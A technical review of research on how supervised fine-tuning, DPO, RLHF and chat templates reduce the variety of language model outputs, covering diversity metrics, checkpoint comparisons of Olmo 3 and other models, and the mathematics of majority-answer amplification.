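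Here newᵢ is 1 if reply i differs from all earlier replies and 0 if it repeats one, and uᵢ is its quality from 1 to 10. With p = 0.8, ten different replies of quality 8 score 8, while one such reply followed by nine repeats scores 1.8. A reward model supplies the quality scores, which is a weakness because it may give higher scores to replies that fit the same conventional taste that narrowed the assistant's range.

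Zhang and colleagues sampled ten replies per prompt from each of 20 assistants at temperature 1. Sixteen of the models averaged fewer than four distinct answers per prompt. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. The very small Llama 3.2 1B averaged the most, 6.7, but its utility score was 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, averaged 5.7 distinct answers and had the highest utility score, 4.6. These models are now old. The benchmark included no base models, so the scores can't show how much variety the assistants lost in post-training.

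Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight worked or studied at one institution, so the team treats the variety in their answers as a lower bound for people in general. The team also acknowledges that any one person would probably name the same car each time.

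### Comparing wording and meaning

Other measures don't need groups. The oldest kind counts *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Dividing the number of different n-grams by the total is simple, but it penalises long replies, since any long text repeats phrases such as "of the". *Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams*, or EAD, corrects for length:

EAD = U / ( V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᴹ) )

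U is the number of different n-grams in the replies, M is the total number of n-grams counting repeats, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in M random draws from V equally likely ones. For example, six rolls of a die show 4.0 different faces on average, so six rolls that show three different faces score 3/4.0 = 0.75. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n from 1 to 5.

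EAD doesn't measure meaning. "The bear went home" and "the animal returned to its den" share only the word "the", so an assistant can score well by telling the same story in different words. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think assistant, while variety of meaning fell by more than half. Part of the rise may be due to the base model's sampling settings, but most of it remains at the recommended settings, where the base model's EAD was 0.36. Someone who measured only vocabulary would conclude that training had made the stories more varied.

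To compare meaning, researchers use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The variety of K replies is then their average distance:

D = 1 − 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs, and cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Identical replies give a distance of 0, and unrelated ones give about 1. Embeddings place the two sentences about the bear close together, but they also depend heavily on topic. An argument for compulsory voting and an argument against it may lie close together because both are about voting, and a worksheet may lie far from a story because of differences nobody values. Shypula and colleagues add that developers usually train and test embedding models on human writing, so these models may be less reliable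 on the stranger text that language models produce.

A third approach tests for contradiction, which is more useful for the voting question. A classifier reads two statements and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, that it contradicts it, or that it does neither. For each pair of replies,

s = P(implies) − P(contradicts)

averaged over both orders, and the variety score is 1 minus the average s. If a pair has a 10% probability of implication and 70% of contradiction, s is −0.6 and the pair scores 1.6. A score near 0 means that the replies imply one another, near 1 that they are logically unrelated, and above 1 that they tend to conflict.

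Such classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues pair the sentences of two replies in order and compare each pair. This works badly if one reply opens with its conclusion and the other with some history. A high score is also ambiguous, because it may come from a model that can generate arguments for several positions or from one that makes different factual errors each time.

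The *Vendi score* combines similarity with the idea of an effective number. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from ecologists, who measure diversity by the exponential of the entropy of species. Ecological indices of this kind have two limitations, according to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023): one must already know how common each species is, and the formula ignores how similar the species are. The Vendi score starts instead from a table of similarities between every pair of replies. It divides the table by the number of replies n and finds its eigenvalues, a set of n numbers that describe how many independent directions the replies spread out in. These add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the effective-number formula:

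Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

For two replies with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The Vendi score is 2 if the replies are unrelated (s = 0) and 1 if they are identical (s = 1). At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.4. If the stories in the table were identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the Vendi score would equal the effective number, which is 4.3 for the base model.

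The score ranges from 1 to the number of replies (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026), so results from ten replies and from sixteen are not comparable. Any flaws in the method used to measure similarity also affect the score. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it from the same embeddings as their average distance and warn that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

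All these measures can also test for sameness across prompts or across models. The evaluator takes one reply to each of many prompts, or one reply from each of several models to the same prompt, and applies the formula to that set. Embeddings are a poor choice for detecting uniform tone across prompts, because a cover letter and a funeral speech differ so much in topic that a shared cheerful tone would hardly affect the distance between their embeddings.

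### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues examine the probabilities behind the text. At each step a model has some number of plausible next tokens, and the *branching factor* is the effective number of these choices, averaged over the reply:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the whole reply and N is its length in tokens. If the model always had two equally likely tokens to choose from, B would be 2 and there would be 2ᴺ equally likely replies.

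Calculating H exactly would mean going through every possible reply, so they estimated it from 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1. For short replies, they calculated the entropy at each step. For long ones, they used the average negative log probability of the chosen tokens, which approaches the same value as replies get longer. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

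The main comparison was between base models and assistants from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times higher than the assistants'. At the start of a reply it could be ten times higher, at about 12 compared with 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The gap also appeared in Qwen and OLMo 2 models, though it was smaller in OLMo 2.

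The difference in branching factor between base and assistant models depends on the settings and the task, however. On science questions with one right answer, much of the difference disappeared at temperature 0.6, where the base Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its assistant version 1.28.

The branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, in base models as well as assistants, and even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, so post-training doesn't cause all the narrowing within a reply. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally declined again. They conclude that the text a model has already generated narrows its options for what comes next, while post-training lowers the starting level and steepens the early fall. Comparisons should therefore use the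 same positions in the text, or long replies will look narrower merely because they are long.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out why the branching factor starts low. Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each reply, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, a small assistant model supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in the reply, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations already present in the base model. The result shows that a few words can be enough to narrow a base model's choices, but not that post-training works only in this way.

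Branching factor is a poor measure of how much replies vary in meaning. If a model gives two near-synonyms equal probability and continues identically after either, the branching factor at that step is 2, although the two replies are practically the same. Small branching factors also compound, so a factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens corresponds to more than 80 million equally likely texts, but nearly all of them could tell the same story. Yang and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the branching factor and counts of distinct n-grams, so neither measure can replace the other.

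Raw branching factors are hard to compare across model families because each family divides text into tokens differently. The ratio between a base model's branching factor and that of its own assistant avoids this problem. Small samples miss rare continuations and so underestimate the branching factor, but this affects the ratio less than the individual values.

Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of separate training steps on story prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In another public set of models, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and adding either DPO or PPO brought it to 2.17. A version that repeated DPO with fresh replies from the model kept more of the breadth. Developers can't tell which step to change by comparing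 only the base and final models, since the step that caused the larger loss differed between the two sizes of OLMo 2.

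## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

To find the training stage that reduced a model's variety, an evaluator needs the model's *checkpoints*, the copies that developers save during training. The evaluator samples replies to the same prompts from each checkpoint and looks for the largest drop in variety. Since 2022, researchers making such comparisons have blamed RLHF, SFT, the choice of training data and, most recently, pretraining.

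### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. janus used *mode collapse*, a term from research on an older kind of generative model, to mean a drastic bias towards particular completions.

When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 said each time, in almost the same words, that the question had no single answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before the stock answer disappeared. janus also rewrote parts of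 a reply and let the model continue. The model usually accommodated the change and then returned to much the same closing sentence.

The original title of the post ended with "due to RLHF". janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, then changed the title and added a correction. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, where janus announced the mistake, quoted OpenAI's description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model replies that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

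The correction meant that SFT could have caused the loss of variety, but it didn't rule out RLHF. According to another commenter, Jan Leike of OpenAI had said that the highly rated replies came mostly from models that had already been trained further. If some of those models had been through RLHF, the SFT model could have learned their habits. janus also described an older OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning for positive sentiment, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party.

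A later Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model had no strong preference for 97. Over four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model, davinci, did not consistently have higher entropy than the two newer models. Commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built both newer models on code-davinci-002. The same objection applies to janus's comparison. Another commenter objected that next-token entropy can't show that a model's stories all end in a wedding if they get there in different ways.

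Outside researchers couldn't determine at which stage variety was lost. They had neither OpenAI's training data nor a matched set of checkpoints, so they needed models whose training they controlled.

### A controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained such models from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries, and then ran PPO with a β of 0.05.

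The team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording (by the EAD measure) and in meaning (by embedding distance). A test for contradictions showed no meaningful difference. The team found the same pattern in five sizes of OPT, another family of models. The RLHF model's summaries were also better, as judged by GPT-4.

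Kirk and colleagues then compared one summary of each post to check whether the model's style had become more uniform across prompts. It had, though the difference was much smaller. To find the cause, they drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method, *best-of-N sampling*, uses the same reward model but doesn't change the language model's weights. The selected summaries were at least roughly as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the uniformity across prompts, and the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

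In a further test, a larger KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of replies to a single prompt, even though it should hold the model closer to its more varied SFT version. Developers therefore can't assume that raising the penalty will protect variety.

These results have two limits. In a preliminary test on models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures suit short texts and that the longer replies of RLHF models distort the comparison. They also started from the SFT model and did not measure the base model's variety. Their experiment therefore shows that RLHF can remove variety that survives SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed.

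O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also measured each step in a controlled setup, and distinguished the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of finished texts. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. They also cite studies that traced narrowing to DPO in stories and to SFT in reasoning. These studies used different tasks, models and data, so their conclusions may all be correct for the cases they examined.

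### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 allows a better comparison because its lines of training share one base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero. Their 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, general instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ.

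The table shows how much variety of meaning remained after each training stage, as a share of the base model's. Each figure is an average over the 15 tasks, with variety measured by embedding distance.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at SFT. Instruct lost 23 percentage points at DPO, compared with 4 for Think. This is partly because Think had less variety left by then, but DPO also removed a larger share of what remained in Instruct (about 37%) than in Think (about 11%). For one-sentence news summaries, Instruct's score fell from 0.28 to 0.08 at DPO, while Think's had already dropped to 0.09 at SFT.

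Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think's answers came mainly from two models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix that included several generations of GPT. On this account, a model trained on a narrow set of answers loses its variety early, while one trained on a broader set keeps more of it until preference training.

However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and another round of SFT, on broader data, raised this to the 62% in the table. This is good evidence that SFT does not always narrow a model. But Think and Instruct differ in their starting points as well as their data, and only Think writes out its reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the data alone.

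Variety also sometimes changed in the opposite direction to the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's variety from 0.11 to 0.14, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.08. In Think, by contrast, reinforcement learning slightly increased variety on most tasks.

RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and kept most of the base model's variety, but this may be mainly because training changed it so little. It kept 99% of that variety when trained with instruction-following rewards and 88% with code rewards. Its performance also improved little. On GSM8K, its versions solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. A fair test of reinforcement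 learning would compare models of similar quality.

Think and Instruct ended up with similar amounts of variety. Sets of sixteen replies had an average Vendi score of about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for either finished assistant. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when a model loses variety, and how suddenly, but not how much it finally has left. This is a lot to infer from two training lines, especially since both passed through the same SFT stage.

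On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think model's replies had 78% less variety than the base model's. They still tended to contradict one another, unlike the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether Think was expressing several defensible positions or was simply inconsistent. An evaluator who cares about opinions therefore has to read the replies or classify the positions in them.

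### Switching off the written reasoning

Think's written reasoning might make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer at once. They did this after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and each time measured variety only in the final answers.

Switching off reasoning had almost no effect on variety in mathematics. The finished Think model scored 0.051 for variety on GSM8K with reasoning and 0.052 without it. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on harder geometry problems. Stories became slightly more varied, rising from 0.20 to 0.25, but the base model scored 0.54. The team concludes that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that switching off reasoning never reverses it.

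The study's own results for summaries contradict the second claim. When the researchers switched off reasoning, variety rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with the base model's 0.28. Quality also fell sharply, with the news summaries' win rate against reference summaries dropping by 48%. Much of the extra variety may therefore come from bad summaries, but the study did not filter summaries by quality, so the amount is unknown.

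This also affects the comparison between Think and Instruct. After SFT, Think's summaries scored 0.17 for Reddit posts and 0.08 for news articles, while Instruct's scored 0.27 and 0.22. Without written reasoning, the same Think checkpoint scored 0.29 and 0.25, slightly above Instruct. Written reasoning could therefore account for the whole gap on these two tasks. On mathematics and factual questions, Instruct stayed well ahead even when Think answered directly, so the explanation based on data is more convincing there.

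### Losses among correct answers

How much of the loss remained among correct answers depended on the task. Karouzos and colleagues report these shares for the six checkable ones:

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

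On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among failed programs. Many quite different texts can satisfy an IFEval request, such as one to write something without commas, and training removed a large part of that range.

On GSM8K, the base model solved a problem in about 8.5 of its 16 attempts, and its correct solutions had a Vendi score of 1.7. The assistants were right in about 15 of 16 attempts, but their correct solutions were more alike. In mathematics the absolute loss of variety is small, because the base model's correct solutions varied little to begin with.

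The low figure for HumanEval depends on the measure. The team also compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent their structure, and found that Think's correct programs had very similar structures. A general-purpose embedding model may miss such similarities. A larger limitation is that no program can check a story or an opinion, so the study does not show how much of the loss was worthwhile for the tasks where variety matters most.

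### Tracing the pattern back to pretraining

All these comparisons assume that the base model starts out varied. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the base model already contains the answers an assistant gives most often, and that post-training brings them out.

They began with checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Tülu 3, a set of assistants built on Llama 3.1. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts. After SFT, the replies to a typical prompt were already very similar. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, different checkpoints repeatedly compared it to a river. The prompts that produced the most uniform replies after SFT also tended to do so after the later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 or higher.

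Fortier and colleagues describe the later changes as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3, where DPO removed about a third of the embedding distance that remained after SFT in both model sizes. The comparison left out the base models, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or the base models already had it.

To test this more directly, the team fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The metaphors taught the model the form "[topic] is a …" without suggesting how to complete it for those topics. In 100 samples per topic, one image was still clearly the most common for four of the five topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. On average, the most common image for each topic appeared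 in 39% of samples.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, the average share of that image rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. When it used a food, such as comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the image at all, although the test prompt was identical to the training prompt. The team concludes that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it.

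That conclusion is too strong for their own data. When they included the sandwich metaphor five to seven times, still less than 1% of the training examples, the model did learn to use it. Fortier and colleagues reply that a single example is a strong test, because assistants converge on many answers that never appear in their fine-tuning data. This is a good argument that a model can develop a favourite answer that isn't in its training data, but it doesn't show that training data can't create one.

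The researchers also tested Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 as base models, without any fine-tuning. The plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" produced varied images. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of samples, while Olmo called it a thief in 85% and Qwen did so in 76%. Metaphors for the other topics converged much less. The most common image for nostalgia appeared in 16% to 31% of samples, and the most common one for hope in about a third.

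The context also affected how strongly a base model converged. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the continuations about time described it as a river, compared with 27% after three less conventional ones, where most of the rest were spread over 26 different images. A base model therefore has no single level of variety to compare with an assistant's.

### Can training data create convergence?

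Post-training could make a model more uniform without teaching it anything new. Suppose a base model treats a request for a metaphor about time as equally likely to appear in a poetry magazine, a school worksheet or a chat with an assistant. Suppose also that it compares time to a river in 5% of the poems, 15% of the worksheets and 85% of the chats, which averages 35%. If SFT makes the model treat every request as part of a chat, it will make that comparison 85% of the time. A user who asks for a metaphor then gets much less variety, even though the model's habits within each kind of document haven't changed.

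Fortier and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues can both be right, because a preference can originate in pretraining while SFT causes the loss of variety that users notice. The origin matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the base model already strongly favours rivers whenever it writes as an assistant, removing rivers from the fine-tuning data won't help much, and the developer would have to train the model on a wider range of images.

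Several results suggest that post-training does more than reveal old preferences. With that friendly opening, base Olmo 3 usually called time a thief, but the sample replies from later Olmo 3 checkpoints compare it to a river. The most common image also sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant in Llama 3.1. Post-training can therefore at least change which of a base model's preferences dominates. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models have several competing associations, and that prompts or training data determine which one appears.

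The pretraining explanation also lacks a mechanism. In a preliminary analysis, how often an image appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which image the model would settle on. Some "base" models, including Olmo 3's, were pretrained partly on instruction data, and Fortier and colleagues suspect the same of Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. A habit learned from such data predates post-training but may still come from an earlier assistant.

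Further evidence that training data can change a model's variety comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They start from a target, such as the answers of real survey respondents, and ask whether a model's answers are more or less varied than that. Their measure is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers are the same:

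C = Σ pᵢ²

They divide the model's C by the target's C to get a ratio R. If people split evenly between yes and no, their C is 0.5. A model that answers yes 90% of the time has a C of 0.82, so R is 1.64, which means the model is too uniform. If people split 90 to 10 and the model splits evenly, R is 0.61, which means the model is too varied.

Fine-tuning on limited data can lead to either error. Suppose that the true split is even, but small samples give half of the trained models a 70/30 split and the other half a 30/70 split. The models are right on average, yet each has a C of 0.58 and is too uniform. On the other hand, a model that starts out evenly split may not move far enough towards a lopsided target, and so remains too varied. Skobelev and colleagues express this as

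average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 p·b) / C(p)

Here p is the target distribution and b is the average error of the trained models. The variance and the squared bias can only push R up. The last term can be negative, and if it is large enough the model ends up too varied. They also prove a limit on the error:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

As a model gets closer to its target, its variety must approach the target's. If the KL divergence between them is 0.01, for example, their collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

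The team fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they were too uniform. With enough data, all four came close to the target ratio of 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

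So SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its training data and has no built-in tendency to narrow it. Those surveys record the answers of many people, whereas most of Think's SFT answers came from two related models. Learning Think's data better could make the assistant narrower, because the data is narrow to begin with. The remedy also has limits. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models for particular tasks with a known human target, which a general assistant lacks for most requests, and later preference training could undo the gain.

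### The effect of the chat template

A *chat template* uses markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers affect variety. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests, both with the full template and as bare text. Each model's weights stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the prompt.

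Prompts without the template produced more variety than prompts with it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 for variety with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, the researchers asked for 1,024 random news items in each format. Without the template, the headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, while with it they were mostly science news.

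They also removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety a little. With plain labels such as "user" and "assistant", variety was still lower than with the bare request. Training seems to have taught the models to write in a narrower way when a prompt is laid out like a chat. Karouzos and colleagues tested only whether written reasoning makes answers more alike, which leaves open how much the rest of the chat format contributes.

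Bare requests, which omit the template, can make a model's answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template, then tested it with and without the template. The model solved 39% of GSM8K problems with the template and 24% without it, and its IFEval score fell from 31% to 16%. Templated replies also won more often when a reward model picked the best of several replies to general requests. Some of the extra variety from bare requests therefore probably comes from worse answers, and the study's variety scores did not take quality into account.

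Training another copy of the model without any template avoided that mismatch. This copy solved 44% of the GSM8K problems and matched the templated model on IFEval. On a set of story prompts, its variety score was 0.53, while the templated model scored 0.42 with its template and 0.55 with bare requests. Yun and colleagues describe the copy as about as varied as the bare-request setup. On two sets of short stories, though, it scored only slightly above the templated model. Removing the template from training may help, but the benefit depends on the task.

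### Attributing a loss to data, method or format

To identify a cause, an evaluator should change one thing at a time and keep the rest fixed. The table lists useful comparisons.

| Possible cause | Keep fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The trained model and the sampling settings | The chat template; whether the model reasons before it answers |
| Habits from pretraining | The base model | A plain opening, sample conversations or an assistant's greeting |
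| Training data | The starting checkpoint, the prompts and the method | Who wrote the answers: one model, several models or many people |
| Training method | The starting checkpoint and the data | SFT on the preferred replies, or DPO on the same pairs |
| Reward model or optimization | The SFT model and the reward model | Best-of-N sampling, or reinforcement learning |

The evaluator should start by comparing acceptable replies from every checkpoint, which shows when variety is lost. This comparison doesn't show why, because each stage usually changes the data and the training method together, and sometimes the format too.

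Format is the easiest cause to test because the test requires no training. If good replies become much more varied without the template, the model can still produce the missing variety, and the format is at least partly responsible. If only bad replies become more varied, removing the template has not recovered any useful variety. If the base model gives the assistant's most common answer after a friendly greeting, the preference for that answer probably predates post-training. If the base model usually gives a different answer, post-training has at least changed which answer is most common.

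Data and method are harder to separate, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a base model on answers from one teacher model, fine-tunes another copy on answers from five, and then applies the same DPO training to both. These are invented results for the effective number of story endings:

| SFT data | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 2.0 | 1.8 |
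| Five teachers | 3.0 | 1.9 |

DPO reduces the number of endings by 0.2 in the first row and 1.1 in the second, so "the loss due to DPO" has no single value. Using more teachers appears to help a lot after SFT but makes almost no difference to the finished assistant. A developer who measured only after SFT would overestimate the benefit, while one who measured only the finished assistants might think the data had no effect, so it is better to report all four numbers.

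Small differences may also be due to chance. The trained models in the survey example ended up with different splits although they learned from the same population, and two runs of the same procedure can differ for similar reasons. Repeating each run a few times, on a small model if necessary, shows how large a difference must be before it is unlikely to be chance. Researchers should then check the result on a larger model, because the two sizes of OLMo 2 behaved differently.

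An outsider who has only the finished assistant can vary the format, and sometimes the system instructions, but can't separate the effects of data, method and pretraining. Separating them requires the checkpoints, and comparing data or methods also requires the means to train new ones.

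## Why preference training favours the majority's answer

When raters disagree, preference training tends to exaggerate the majority's lead. If 80% of them prefer one ending for a bear story, the trained model may write that ending almost every time. This can happen even when the data contain no mistakes and the training works properly, because it follows from the two formulas behind RLHF and DPO.

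### From an 80/20 split to a million to one

Suppose the starting model, normally the SFT model, writes two endings equally often. In ending A, the seal comes home with the bear, and in ending B, the bear goes home alone. When raters compare the two, 80% choose A.

The Bradley-Terry formula links this share, p, to the scores of the two endings. Solving it for the difference in scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

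For p = 0.8 the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39 points. A reward model that learns this difference predicts the raters' split exactly, so no variety has disappeared yet.

The second formula, for the best solution under a KL penalty, multiplies each ending's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by a constant. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the constant:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

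So the trained model's odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Here the starting odds are 1 and the raters' odds are 4. At β = 1, the model writes A four times as often as B, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result in the form π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p^(1/β). The result also applies to DPO, because DPO and RLHF have the same best solution. They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's answer if both answers start out equally likely.

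| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | practically 100% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The penalty is too small to prevent this. If the model moves from writing A half the time to writing it every time, its average reward rises by half of 1.39, or 0.69 points. The KL divergence also rises by 0.69, but at β = 0.1 that subtracts only 0.07 points.

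Slocum and colleagues extend the result to questions with many answers, where p becomes the share of people who like an answer best. In the imaginary country where 54% oppose compulsory voting and 34% support it, training at β = 0.1 from equal starting probabilities would give "no" about 99% of the time and "yes" about 1%. The answers of the undecided and of those who want to strip non-voters of their citizenship would almost never appear. This version also assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which implies that if one answer became unavailable, its supporters would divide among the others in proportion to those answers' existing support. That is doubtful in politics, since people who want to punish non-voters would presumably choose "yes" over "no".

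The same arithmetic applies to methods of solving a problem. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will work. At β = 0.1, the model would try coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts. In sixteen attempts, it would have a 24% chance of trying them at least once, whereas a model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try them.

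They also argue that a model will settle on one of two synonyms even if raters hardly care which it uses. Whether it does depends more on the strength of the preference and on β than they suggest. If raters are exactly indifferent, the formula doesn't change the starting odds. A 52/48 preference gives the favoured word 69% of the time at β = 0.1, and the other word almost disappears only when β is down to about 0.01.

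### Reward or penalty?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. This may seem odd, since the penalty is supposed to hold the model near its more varied starting point. Their argument rests on splitting the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, so this part favours variety. The other part favours replies that were already likely under the starting model. The single weight β multiplies both, so a developer who lowers β to give the reward more influence also weakens the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose a separate weight for each part, a method they call Soft Preference Learning.

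*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards the majority's answer to maximising average reward, not to the KL penalty, which opposes it. The case without a penalty supports this view. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider raters who split 51/49 between two replies. With no penalty, a model maximises average reward by giving the majority's reply every time. Some developers do train without a KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage.

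The two accounts use the same mathematics. The reward causes the concentration, and the penalty is too weak at the usual settings to stop it. Removing the penalty would make the concentration worse.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same best solution to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that every answer the starting model might give keeps some probability, but that probability could be one in a million. At that probability, readers would have to request about 700,000 stories to have an even chance of seeing one in which the bear goes home alone.

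### When the starting model already has a favourite

Xiao and colleagues show that, at β = 1, RLHF reproduces the raters' preferences only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability. Starting models rarely do this, and when they don't, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting odds. Suppose the starting model writes ending A 99% of the time and ending B the rest of the time, but 80% of raters prefer B. The trained model's odds in favour of A are then 99 × 1/4, or about 25 to 1, so it still writes A 96% of the time.

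In the extreme case, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*, in which the model almost completely disregards some people's preferences. They prove that it can happen even when the reward model represents those preferences perfectly, so improving the reward model is not enough to prevent it.

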